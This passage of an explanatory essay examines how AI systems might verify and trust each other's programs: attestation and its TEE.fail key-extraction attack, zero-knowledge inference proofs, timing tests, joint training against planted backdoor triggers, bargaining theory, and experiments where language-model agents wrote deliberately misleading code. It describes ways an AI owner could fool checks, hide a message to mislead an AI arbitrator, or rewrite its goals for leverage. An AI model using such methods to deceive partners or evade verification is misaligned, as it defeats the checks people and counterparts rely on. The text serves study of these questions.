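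In October 2025, researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device costs less than $1,000 to build from ordinary electronic parts. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that the attack exploits a shortcut in how the processors encrypt memory, where encrypting the same data with the same key always gives the same result. By watching the encrypted traffic, the researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines. Someone with such a key can sign a report claiming that a machine is running software that it isn't. The researchers used stolen keys to run AI programs with no protection while still passing NVIDIA's checks.

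According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix. The attack requires physical access to the machine, as SecurityWeek notes, so it is a limited worry for someone renting a server from a reputable company. It is much more serious for two AIs that distrust each other, because the party likely to cheat owns the machine and can open it. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting to the properties of large generative models, explicitly excludes such attacks from the threats it defends against. Until chipmakers fix the flaw, the two sides would need to keep the machine somewhere that neither can reach alone.

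Even a perfect attestation report identifies a program without predicting its behaviour. The reports described in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* include details of the hardware, its built-in software and the start-up process. A network with a hidden trigger would get a valid report, just as an honest one would. Attestation is therefore most useful when the partner already has some reason to trust the weights, for example because they match its own.

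A report about one machine also can't rule out the existence of another machine elsewhere. The two sides can partly solve this by giving the attested program sole control of whatever is at stake. For example, if an account accepts only orders signed with that program's key, a hidden copy can't spend the money. But for a promise not to attack, this works no better than the negotiator programs did.

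### Proofs that an output came from particular weights

A cryptographic proof can replace trust in the chipmaker. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the owner publishes a fingerprint of the weights and sends a proof with each output. The proof shows that the network with that fingerprint produced the output from the stated input. It is "zero-knowledge", meaning that it reveals nothing else about the weights.

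The partner can check the output without repeating the whole calculation. Most of a network's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the owner says that table A times table B equals table C, and each table has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating this in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications of two numbers. The partner can instead choose a random list of 4,096 numbers, r, and check whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes about 50 million. If any number in C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, as long as the owner couldn't predict r. Proof systems use more elaborate random checks, which also let the owner keep the tables secret.

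The model's owner, who produces the proof, does most of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. Producing the proof took 388 seconds, and checking it took 2.4 seconds.

The same paper proposes a much faster method. The owner commits to every intermediate number in the calculation, then reveals only the numbers and weights along a path through the network. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds and the check about 12. But the partner gets weaker evidence, because the check might miss a change elsewhere in the network. The owner also reveals a few weights each time.

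*NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof for each layer of a model, so many computers can work on the proofs at once. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* describes a framework that can handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Its proofs stay the same size and take the same time to check however large the model is, but the owner has to do more work for a larger model.

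These proofs each cover particular outputs, so an owner could send valid proofs for everything it shows its partner and use another network for everything else. It could also run the agreed weights with dishonest instructions, so the partner has to check the input too. The proofs prevent cheating only if the action at stake cannot happen without one, as when a program releases a payment only if the order comes with a valid proof. A six-minute delay would be acceptable for a large payment but not for controlling a vehicle.

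*Proof of Collusion* takes a more optimistic view, in which AIs use such methods to show each other that they are trustworthy. In principle, an AI could prove that it has a formal proof of its own cooperation without revealing the proof or its weights. A FairBot that accepted this evidence could cooperate with an AI whose code it had never seen. But the AI would first need the formal proof, and nobody knows how to produce one for a large network.

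### Timing tests

A partner that doesn't trust the chipmaker's keys can use the chip's speed as evidence instead.

1. The partner sends a program that calculates a checksum, a number that depends on everything in the chip's memory. It reads the memory in an order set by a random number that the partner has just chosen.
2. The partner has designed the program to run as fast as that kind of chip allows. Suppose an honest machine takes 10 seconds.
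3. A machine with something to hide must intercept each read that would reveal it and substitute the expected data. If that raises the time to at least 12 seconds, a correct answer within 11 seconds is evidence that the machine is hiding nothing.

The test fails if the owner can pass the question to a faster chip, or has secretly built one. Delays on a long-distance connection can also hide the extra time, so it helps to keep the verifier close to the chip. Gu and colleagues mention SAGE, a 2023 system that checked a GPU from a protected area on a nearby Intel processor. This solves the distance problem but requires the partner to trust Intel again.

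*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a program that identifies a GPU by measuring how long each part of it takes to reach each region of memory. The pattern of timings is stable enough to recognise an individual chip, and it also reveals the chip's model. NVIDIA's B200, for example, consists of two joined pieces of silicon, and reaching memory across the join takes 15.5 billionths of a second longer. The method needs no key from the manufacturer. It is meant for customers who want to check that they are getting the hardware they pay for, and it doesn't identify the network the chip is running.

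A timing test also covers only the moment it runs. Suppose the partner makes 60 checks a day at random times. If the owner runs a different program 5% of the time, the checks will catch it on about 95% of days. If the owner needs the other program for only one minute, the chance of catching it is about 4%. Random checks can therefore protect a long-running arrangement much better than they can prevent a single decisive betrayal.

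### Training a successor together

Building a successor jointly avoids some of these difficulties because both sides watch the process from the start, as in Freeman's procedure. If the successor is a neural network, they also have to check the training that produces its weights.

The two sides can begin by agreeing on the random numbers used to set the starting weights. Each side chooses a long random number and sends the other a cryptographic fingerprint of it. Once both fingerprints have arrived, they reveal the numbers and add them. The fingerprints prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's, so neither can choose starting weights that plant the kind of trigger Goldwasser and colleagues described.

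The training data is harder to check. The two sides can use fingerprints to confirm that they have the same data, but one of them may have contributed examples that teach the network to favour it in rare situations. A data set of 10 trillion tokens would take 116 days to read at a million tokens a second. More computers would shorten this, but the inspectors would also have to recognise harmful examples, and some examples might do harm only in combination.

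Both sides could verify the training run by carrying it out separately and comparing the resulting weights. This doubles the cost and requires their machines to round numbers in exactly the same way. It would be cheaper for one side to do the training and save its progress at 1,000 points, and for the other to repeat a random sample of the stretches between them. But if the first side tampered with only one stretch, repeating 50 would give just a 5% chance of catching it. A 95% chance would require repeating 950, which is nearly the whole run.

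A cryptographic proof of training would avoid the repetition. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such proofs would take for models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. It bases the estimates on the sum of times for individual operations, measured on artificial data with one training example at a time. It does not prove a complete training run, and the most advanced models are far larger than those it covers.

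The two sides might also distrust the computers. One side could supply 100 supposedly identical machines and let the other choose 99 to take apart. If exactly one machine has a hidden modification, and the inspectors can recognise it, that machine has only a 1% chance of being the one left.

### Weaknesses in current cryptography

Several of these remedies depend on mathematical problems that people have assumed are too hard to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased AI models, researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected methods, but said the weaknesses do not affect the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics to resist future quantum computers.

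Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged the operators of sensitive government systems to move to post-quantum methods faster. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) infers from the advisory's wording that the problem lies in the elliptic curves that underlie many digital signatures, specifically those of the most common size, 256 bits. He thinks that larger curves and RSA, an older method, might be safe for now. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure about the inference, because earlier guidance already recommended those alternatives. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

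On 6 December, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, warned that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system used by some privacy apps (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation* (2026) identifies the system as BN254, an elliptic curve used in some SNARKs, a family of short cryptographic proofs.

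If Valsorda is right about elliptic curves, the remedies fare differently.

| Remedy | What it depends on | Effect of weak elliptic curves |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's attestation reports | Elliptic-curve signatures | A cheat might forge a report without opening the machine |
| Short proofs that use affected curves | The difficulty of problems about those curves | A cheat might prove something false |
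| Proofs that reveal one path through a network | Hashes | The commitments still hold |
| Timing tests | The speed of the chip | The measurement still works, but messages need safer signatures |
| Joint construction | Observation, and hashes for the random numbers | Mostly none |

Engineers can replace the weak methods, but doing so sometimes has drawbacks. In tests on Llama-2-7B, the proofs that relied on hashes were nearly twenty times as long as zkLLM's. Replacing a signature method built into a chip may require a new chip.

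According to the joint statement, the weaknesses had always existed, and two companies found them with AI that nobody else could use. Even with better standards, an AI negotiating with a more capable one can't be sure that its partner hasn't privately found a way to break the method they both rely on. Cryptographic assurances are therefore most convincing between AIs of similar ability.

### What openness costs

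A side that hands over its weights can't take them back, and it may have to go first. If each side most wants to see the other's weights while keeping its own private, exchanging weights is itself a prisoner's dilemma, much like Bill and Rose's exchange of caps by post.

A partner with a copy can also use it to search for messages that make the AI concede, and having the weights makes this search much faster. The partner can work backwards through the network to calculate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, using about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. Without the weights, they would have to change the input and see what happens. For VGG-16, an image classifier whose input has 150,528 values, changing one value at a time would take more than 150,000 runs to get the same information. The partner might also recover private information that the network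 had memorised from its training data.

Disclosure gives away less when an AI is built on weights that anyone can download. But its instructions and memory may still be secret, and they may contain things a negotiator wants to hide, such as the worst terms it would accept.

### Sealed inspection

Both sides might avoid these costs by having their AIs examined in a sealed setting that reveals only the verdict.

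1. The two sides agree on an inspection program, and each reads it.
2. A sealed machine loads the program and proves by attestation that it is running it.
3. Each side sends its weights, instructions and memory in encrypted form, so that only the program can read them.
4. The program examines both AIs and announces whether they would keep the agreement.
5. The machine erases everything else.

A one-word verdict can't reveal billions of weights, but repeated verdicts can leak smaller secrets. If one side could choose the question each time, it would need only 19 yes-or-no answers to find the four-letter password in Kovařík and colleagues' example. The two sides therefore have to limit the number of inspections and agree on the questions in advance. They must also make sure nothing else, such as how long the inspection takes, gives information away.

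Who hosts the machine also matters. If one side does, it could attack the machine with a device like the one in TEE.fail, which would let it steal the other side's weights and falsify the verdict. A neutral host or a jointly built machine would be safer.

The inspection program also has to be able to judge a neural network. *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* (Schneier, 2025) discusses a proposal to use a capable AI model as the go-between for problems too large or complex for cryptography. The model would see both sides' private information and reveal only the agreed result. But both sides would then have to trust another neural network, and one of them might know how to mislead it, perhaps by hiding a message to it in the material it inspects.

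The Center on Long-Term Risk considers a similar arbitrator with far more computing power than the AIs it judges. If several AIs built it together, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. But the arbitrator might cost more than the agreements it made possible were worth, and even a large advantage in ability might not be enough to understand the AIs. The Center points out that people have billions of nerve cells but still mostly fail to understand the 302 in the roundworm *C. elegans*. The comparison is imperfect, because a map of the worm's nerve connections doesn't give their strengths, whereas the arbitrator would have every weight in the AIs' networks.

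The verdict applies only to the AIs the two sides submitted. Each side would still need evidence from outside the sealed machine about which AI controls the other's resources, and would have to keep checking after the deal.

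## Whether transparency settles how to divide the gains

Suppose two AIs can each read the other's program, understand it fully and be certain that it is the one that will run. According to premise 4, this knowledge is enough to reach good agreements and to keep them. Programs like FairBot show how this knowledge can help AIs keep an agreement, but the AIs must first agree on terms.

Tennenholtz's result about program games is a folk theorem. It shows that an outcome can be an equilibrium if the players can bring it about and it gives each of them at least what they can guarantee themselves, which is 1 point in the prisoner's dilemma. Even some very lopsided plans qualify. For example, the players could use a shared lottery so that A defects while B cooperates two times in three, and both cooperate otherwise. A then averages 4.33 points and B averages 1. If both submit copy-matching programs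 that carry out this plan and defect against any other text, B can't gain by switching, because no other program would get it more than 1 point.

The players still have to settle on one of these many equilibria. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that this limits the value of folk theorems. Players who can commit could reach any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. But whether a particular outcome is better for both depends on what would happen without an agreement, and the players may disagree about that.

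### Two programs that each demand 60

Suppose two AIs can share 100 units of computing time if they agree on a split, and get nothing otherwise. Each submits one of two programs. "Insist" demands 60 units and refuses less, whatever the other program is. "Yield" accepts 40 units if the other program is Insist, and otherwise splits the time equally.

| Units for first and second AI | Second AI insists | Second AI yields |
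|---|---|---|
| First AI insists | 0 and 0 | 60 and 40 |
| First AI yields | 40 and 60 | 50 and 50 |

Both programs are short and easy to read. But if both AIs submit Insist, they get nothing, because neither program changes its demand based on what it reads.

An AI could have a good reason to insist. If it thinks the other will yield with probability y, insisting brings 60y units on average and yielding brings 50y + 40(1 − y). Insisting is better whenever y is above 80%, so two AIs that are each 85% sure the other will yield will both insist. Neither has misread any code, because each had to choose its program before seeing the other's.

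More flexible programs can fail too. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) imagine two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their employers. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. An assistant could submit a program that holds out for its favourite slot unless the other program is "always choose my slot", in which case it gives way. This program gets its favourite slot against programs that yield and avoids a clash with one that never does. But the best reply to it is "always choose my slot". If each assistant expects the other to submit the flexible program, both submit the inflexible one and the meeting never happens.

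### Enforcement and bargaining

Dai did not claim to have solved this problem. He designed his merger scheme to replace courts, and assumed that the AIs had some way to reach agreements. He said in 2009 that a solution that also eliminated bargaining would be better, but might be too ambitious.

In 2019 another reader called bargaining a big obstacle to human cooperation and gave three examples: children fighting over a toy, a married couple arguing about the dishes, and war. Dai thought enforcement was usually the bigger part of the problem. He pointed out that academics often concentrate on getting papers published instead of working on the most important problems. He thought they do this because an agreement to reward publishing is easy to enforce and one to reward important work is not, so better bargaining wouldn't change it.

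If Dai is right about people, AIs that were better than people only at enforcing agreements would already have a large advantage. But his examples come from companies and universities, which have managers and established rules. AIs with no common authority may be more like the governments in the mackerel dispute, which had the same scientific advice and still couldn't agree on shares.

Dai also suggested that AIs with access to their own utility functions could feed them into a formal bargaining rule, but there are several such rules, and they give different results. Suppose the first AI values each of 100 units of computing time equally, while the second has no use for more than 50. A rule that John Nash proposed in 1950 maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each AI 50 units. A rule that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 gives each side the same fraction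 of the most it could gain. The first AI gets about 67 units and the second about 33, which is two-thirds of the maximum for each. The AIs could know everything about each other's goals and still disagree about which rule to use.

An AI could also change its goals before disclosing them. If both AIs value every unit equally, Nash's rule gives them 50 each. But if one first rewrites itself to value only the units it gets beyond its first 60, the same rule gives it 80. If both do this, no split gives both of them anything they value, and they do as badly as two Insist programs even though both disclosed their goals honestly.

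### Which causes of war transparency removes

Fearon's account of war shows how much transparency could achieve. In his model, side A would win a war against side B with probability p, and fighting would cost them c₁ and c₂ respectively, as shares of the prize. Both sides prefer peace if A's share is between p − c₁ and p + c₂. With $100 at stake, even odds and costs of $20 each, this range runs from $30 to $70. Fearon considers whether private information, an inability to commit, or a prize that cannot be divided could stop two rational sides from reaching a deal within the range.

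Perfect transparency removes the problem of private information. Two rational sides that know the same facts will agree on p. They also have less reason to fight for their reputation, because an AI wouldn't need to prove its resolve by fighting if everyone could read it. Fearon notes that a state may choose a costly war over concessions that would make it look weak to others, and that some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way.

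Whether transparency solves the commitment problem depends on how long the disclosed program stays in control. Fearon's example is preventive war, in which a declining power attacks a rising one before it grows too strong. Suppose A's chance of winning is 50% now but will be 90% next year. Fighting would then leave B worse off than getting nothing, so A could demand the whole $100. B expects to net $30 from fighting today, so it attacks, although both sides would do better if A let B keep $40 permanently. A cannot credibly promise this, because it will gain by breaking the promise once it is stronger. Two AIs improving at different speeds would face the same problem. A program that also controlled A's conduct next year would solve it, but reading A's current program is not enough if A can replace it.

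Fearon found indivisible prizes the least convincing explanation for war, because side payments and lotteries can divide almost anything. Mafia families, for example, have apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. As Powell argued, the real difficulty is getting both sides to honor such arrangements. Dai gave an example in 2019 in which country A would win a war with 90% probability and each side would lose $1 trillion by fighting. They could instead roll a ten-sided die that A wins on nine faces. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway, which would cut B's chance of escaping conquest from 10% to 1%. Programs that controlled both sides' forces could prevent this.

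Transparency with lasting commitment could therefore deal with all three of Fearon's causes, but it would not determine where the two sides settle between $30 and $70. In his model of preventive war, Fearon lets one side make a demand that the other must either accept or fight. Here, that side takes $70, leaving the other only the $30 it expects from fighting. The power to commit can also cause a war. If both sides bound themselves to a final demand of $70, they would fight even though they agreed about the odds and could enforce any deal.

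### Disclosing a secret without giving it away

Transparency is dangerous for a side whose strength depends on a secret, as Japan's did in 1904. Suppose again that $100 is at stake and fighting costs each side $20. One side has a secret plan that gives it a 95% chance of winning, and the other thinks the odds are even. The first side expects $75 from fighting and the second expects $30, so no split satisfies both. But if the first side reveals its plan, the second can prepare for it, and the odds might then really become even.

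In 2023 Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed that programs could disclose information conditionally. Each program reads the other first and reveals its secret only if the other will not exploit it. In this example, both programs could be written to use the information only to calculate a split that gives each side its true expected payoff from fighting, plus half of the $40 they save by not fighting. The first side would then get $95 instead of $75, and the second would get $5 instead of losing an average of $15 in a war. The second side would have preferred to learn the plan and prepare for it, but the first side's program would not have revealed the plan to a program written to do that.

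The secret must stay inside the program that calculates the split. This is easy to arrange for a small program that erases its memory, but harder if the whole AI has to examine the plan to judge whether it would work. The two sides must also agree on the formula for the split in advance, because conditional disclosure can reveal how much they gain from a deal but not how they should share it.

### When cooperative programs are incompatible

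In the prisoner's dilemma, equal cooperation is an obvious goal, but two sound programs can still fail to reach it, as a copy-matching program and FairBot do. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld showed that any two of four more flexible programs can cooperate in equilibrium: FairBot, PrudentBot, his own simulating program, and CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate". The copy-matching program is incompatible with all four.

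PrudentBot is compatible with the simulating program only if PrudentBot's standards are not too strict. If the simulating program cooperates without checking 10% of the time, it defects against a constant defector only 90% of the time. PrudentBot will cooperate with it if the required proof is of at least 90% defection in this test, but will defect if themark is set at 95%, and the simulating program will then usually defect too. PrudentBot then averages 1.4 points and the simulating program 0.9, instead of 3 each. Two designers working separately could easily choose incompatible numbers.

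CIMCIC, a program from Critch and colleagues, cooperates if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. A proof that both cooperate would also prove the implication each is searching for, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, is more worrying. It seems kinder than FairBot because it never exploits anyone. Two CUPODs cooperate when they can search only for proofs of up to ten characters, and defect only when they can search further, so understanding each other better makes them stop cooperating. Critch and colleagues suggest that the same could happen to institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to predict betrayal. They advise such institutions to adopt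 policies more like FairBot's before revealing their inner workings.

These results are for a game with only two moves. Critch and colleagues also describe a game with a third move, "encroach", which is more tempting than defection and more harmful to the other player. A sensible program might aim for mutual cooperation, settle for mutual defection if that fails, and encroach only as a last resort. They left open the problem of writing such a program with a limited proof search and showing that it works with suitable partners. Dividing 100 units of computing time involves far more possible outcomes, and the two sides may not agree on which is the natural one to aim for.

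### The race to commit first

If the second AI sees that the first has irrevocably submitted Insist, its best reply is to yield and take 40 units. Each AI therefore wants to commit first and make sure the other knows. Some writers call this a commitment race. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares such commitments to throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The race gives AIs a reason to commit early, when they know least about each other. If both commit before either sees the other's program, they may both insist and get nothing.

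Readable programs make the race worse because a commitment influences others only if they know about it. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union apparently built a system that could launch a nuclear counterattack with minimal human involvement, but it told outsiders little about it, which undermined the system's value as a deterrent. An AI that can show its program to everyone would not have this problem.

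The same ability makes threats credible. Suppose A can destroy equipment worth 50 to B, losing 5 itself, and demands 30 to leave it alone. If A decides whether to destroy the equipment only after B refuses, B can ignore the threat, because A would lose 5 and gain nothing by carrying it out. But if A's program is certain to carry out the threat, B does better to pay. B could defend itself with a program that never pays, since A would have no reason to threaten such a program. But if A commits to carrying out the threat and B commits to never paying, each before seeing the other's program, A loses 5 and B loses 50.

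The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that promises to cooperate may be easier to make credible than threats, because verifying a complicated commitment takes effort from both sides and the target of a threat has no reason to help. The exception is a simple automatic device, which anyone can understand without help. Such devices suit threats better than detailed trade agreements. This is a particular concern for neural networks, because an AI whose weights nobody can read might be unable to make a credible promise about how it will treat a partner in unforeseen situations, but it could still connect a ten-line program to something destructive.

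### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one side better off and nobody worse off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves no one worse off, however the original bargaining would have gone. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties that would go to war over a territory. They could instead tell their representatives to accept a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Neither has to accept the other's idea of a fair share, and both avoid the harm of fighting.

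DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements into programs that can renegotiate.

1. Each program contains a default strategy, such as Insist.
2. If both programs can renegotiate, each works out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs name the same improvement on it, they carry out the improvement.
4. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

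The two assistants arranging a meeting could both agree to replace a clash with slot 3, and each employer would then get 1 instead of 0. For any given default, an AI loses nothing by adding this procedure, as long as others don't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

The programs still have to name the same improvement. To make this easier, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program, and then choose from the overlap. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, players have no reason to refuse a guaranteed minimum for everyone, equal to the least that each could get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, this minimum is 1 for each employer. If 60–40, 50–50 and 40–60 are the only efficient ways to share the computing time, it is 40 units for each AI. But if the AIs can choose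 any split of the 100 units, the minimum is zero, because giving everything to one side is also efficient. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players may fail to improve on the minimum, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

A guaranteed minimum can also encourage tougher bargaining. If two Insist programs get 40 units each instead of nothing, insisting is never worse than yielding, because it brings the same 40 units as yielding against an AI that insists, and 60 instead of 50 against one that yields. Two AIs that would have yielded and received 50 each might now both insist and get 40 each.

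Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by improving the outcomes in a way that keeps the players' incentives the same. In one example, a version of chicken, the second player has an extra move, "concede", which gives the first player 8 points and the second none. The second player would never choose this move, because swerving is always better for it. But conceding produces the most points in total, so both could benefit if the first player shared its points.

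The two players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper instead of playing the original game. They commit in advance to the real moves and payments that will follow from each combination.

| What the players choose | Points in the original game | Points in the new game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
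| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Each score in the new game is half the original score plus 2.5. In both games, a player should dare only if it is more than five-sixths sure that the other will swerve. It is therefore reasonable to expect the players to make the same choices in both. If they do, neither can be worse off in the new game, so they can agree to play it even if they disagree completely about who will swerve.

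This method cannot help the two AIs that are dividing 100 units. The 60–40 and 40–60 splits already use everything available, so an improvement would have to leave both unchanged. To preserve incentives, it must also multiply all of an AI's scores by one number and add a second number to each. The only such rule that keeps 40 and 60 the same keeps every other score the same too, so two AIs that each insist on 60 would still get nothing.

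Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest the AIs agree that, if both insist, they will still claim the 100 units but give them to whoever holds a certificate. The AIs would still get nothing from the game in that case, but they could sell the certificate to an outsider in advance and split the proceeds. Suppose each AI insists one time in five, which is an equilibrium of this game. Both then insist 4% of the time, so the certificate is worth 4 units. On average the AIs get 96 units from the game and 4 from the sale, for the full 100. However, the buyer profits if the AIs fail to agree, so it must have no way to influence them. The AIs also must not learn the price until they have played, because it could change what they expect from each other.

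There are often several safe improvements, and some favour one player over the other, so choosing among them is another bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Allowing payments between the players made safe improvements more common and more valuable, but it tended to make choosing among them harder. If the players can't agree on an improvement, they play the original game and still risk its worst outcome.

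## What AI systems have done when shown each other's strategies

The theory of program games shows which programs could cooperate, but not whether players will write them. People first tested this in tournaments that anyone could enter. More recently, researchers have had language models read strategies, write them and decide what the strategies require.

### Tournaments between programs written by people

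In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a tournament in which programs played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after receiving each other's source code. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry that cooperated if its opponent would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. A program that cooperated only with unconditional cooperators could have exploited this entry by defecting while it cooperated.

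Twenty-one programs entered a prisoner's dilemma tournament, and each played the other 20. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three scored 39, 38 and 36 points, and all three ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. The winner defected about 80% of the time.

Luck strongly affected this ranking. Three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 points, although they behaved identically. When a participant reran the tournament 100 times, the winner averaged 35.0 points and two other programs overtook it, neither by cooperating. The new leader, with 37.1 points, cooperated only with the three unconditional cooperators. Against everyone else it waited nine seconds and then defected, so that an opponent that ran it more than once would exceed the time limit and get nothing. The runner-up, with 36.2 points, was supposed to copy its opponent's move,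 but in the original tournament it defected against everyone. Its author had expected the tournament to include many more programs of the same kind.

One participant thought the most ambitious programmers had prepared for each other and neglected the simple programs that made up much of the field. Some entries were also careless. One entrant admitted submitting a program after noticing that it cooperated with a constant defector and defected against its own copy.

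In 2014 a forum user, tetronian2, organized a successor tournament in which programs could run each other but not see each other's code. Eleven programs entered, and each pair played 100 rounds. The most successful programs simulated their opponents, cooperated with those that would punish a defection, and defected against the rest. They nearly always cooperated with each other. But the programmer of one of the two joint winners thought plain tit for tat would have done about as well, so the many rounds may have mattered more than the simulations.

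In a 2020 study by Hutter, reinforcement learners (programs that improve by trial and error) were transparent to each other, and each took account of how the other was learning. They reliably learned to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but had much more difficulty reaching a good outcome in the game of chicken.

### Predicting behaviour from code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models can understand strategies written as code. They collected 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated, and checked the answers by running the programs.

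Many of these programs have descriptive names, which could reveal the answer. So the researchers made a masked version of each program, without comments or meaningful class names, and an obfuscated version, in which they replaced every name with a random string. The table shows how often some of the models were right.

| Model | Original code | Masked code | Obfuscated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
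| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

When it answered immediately, Mistral Small did worse than it would have by always giving the more common of the two answers, which would score at least 50%. The better models lost little accuracy without the names, which suggests that they were following the logic of the code. All the models were less accurate on average when a program used randomness, as Oesterheld's simulating program does.

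An accuracy of 88% would be enough for conditional cooperation in many of the populations that Gauthier considered. If two conditional cooperators each judge the other correctly 88% of the time, both are correct in about 77% of their encounters, while a defector fools a cooperator 12% of the time. The ratio of 77% to 12% is about 6.5, which meets Gauthier's threshold if slightly more than a tenth of the population are conditional cooperators. But this assumes that defectors are no harder to recognize than the programs in the test, whose authors had no reason to disguise them from a language model. The test also covered only how each program would treat the most harmless possible opponent.

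### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. They told "self-interested" agents simply to maximize their payoff, "honest" agents to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and "deceptive" agents to use deception where it helped, including code that would mislead a reader.

Each contest had ten stages. In each stage, an agent could look at the program its opponent had submitted in the previous stage. It then described a new strategy in English and turned it into a program. The two new programs received each other's code and played ten rounds of a game. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

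The two games were the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coloured coins. Taking a coin of one's own colour earns 1 point, while taking one of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2 points. Tit for tat and similar strategies for the prisoner's dilemma are common in models' training text, but the Coin Game has no such well-known solution.

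All three types generally scored best against honest agents. The self-interested and deceptive agents exploited the honest ones, but the losses were moderate, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Another model, GPT-4o, classified most of the honest agents' strategies as defences against the opponent's previous program. By the same classification, deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they made much use of feints, meaning programs meant mainly to mislead.

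It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from visible code, because the agents met repeatedly, and repetition can support cooperation even between players who cannot read each other's programs. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler over time and came to resemble tit for tat, which needs only the history of play. But the agents still paid attention to each other between stages, since GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of later programs to be unrelated to the opponent's previous one.

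The researchers also calculated how a mixed population would change if the types that scored above average became more common. In the Coin Game, self-interested agents replaced both other types. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest agents and of deceptive agents were both stable. If these results hold more widely, making code visible doesn't ensure that honest agents will prevail, and the outcome may depend on which type is common at the start.

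Lin and colleagues independently tried a similar method with o4-mini. Two agents took turns reading each other's current program and writing the best reply they could. A procedure then used the scores and any error messages to revise the model's instructions, but left its weights unchanged. In three simple games, the agents quickly found the best joint outcome. In one of these games, the best pair of moves earned each player 11 points, but a mismatch could lose each of them 30.

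The agents did less well in a game where they crossed a grid and picked up food together. Some attempts came close to the best known score, but the average was erratic and fell towards the end. Some of the programs also failed to run. In all four games the players had the same interests, so neither could gain by betraying the other. The experiment therefore tested whether agents can coordinate by reading code, not whether they can trust each other.

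### Strategies written in plain English

Glass devised a game in which a language model applies the players' written strategies. One player either splits 60 units equally with the other or takes them all. Each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so splitting them gives each player 3.43 points, while taking them all gives the player who takes them 4.11 and the other nothing.

Each pair plays twice, switching roles the second time, and the two decisions together form a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who share get 6.87 points each, and two who take get 4.11 each. If one takes and the other shares, the taker gets 7.55 and the sharer 3.43.

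Glass entered nine strategies totaling about 500 words. Claude Opus 4.6 made all 81 decisions, including those in which a strategy met a copy of itself. The table counts each strategy as one of its own nine partners.

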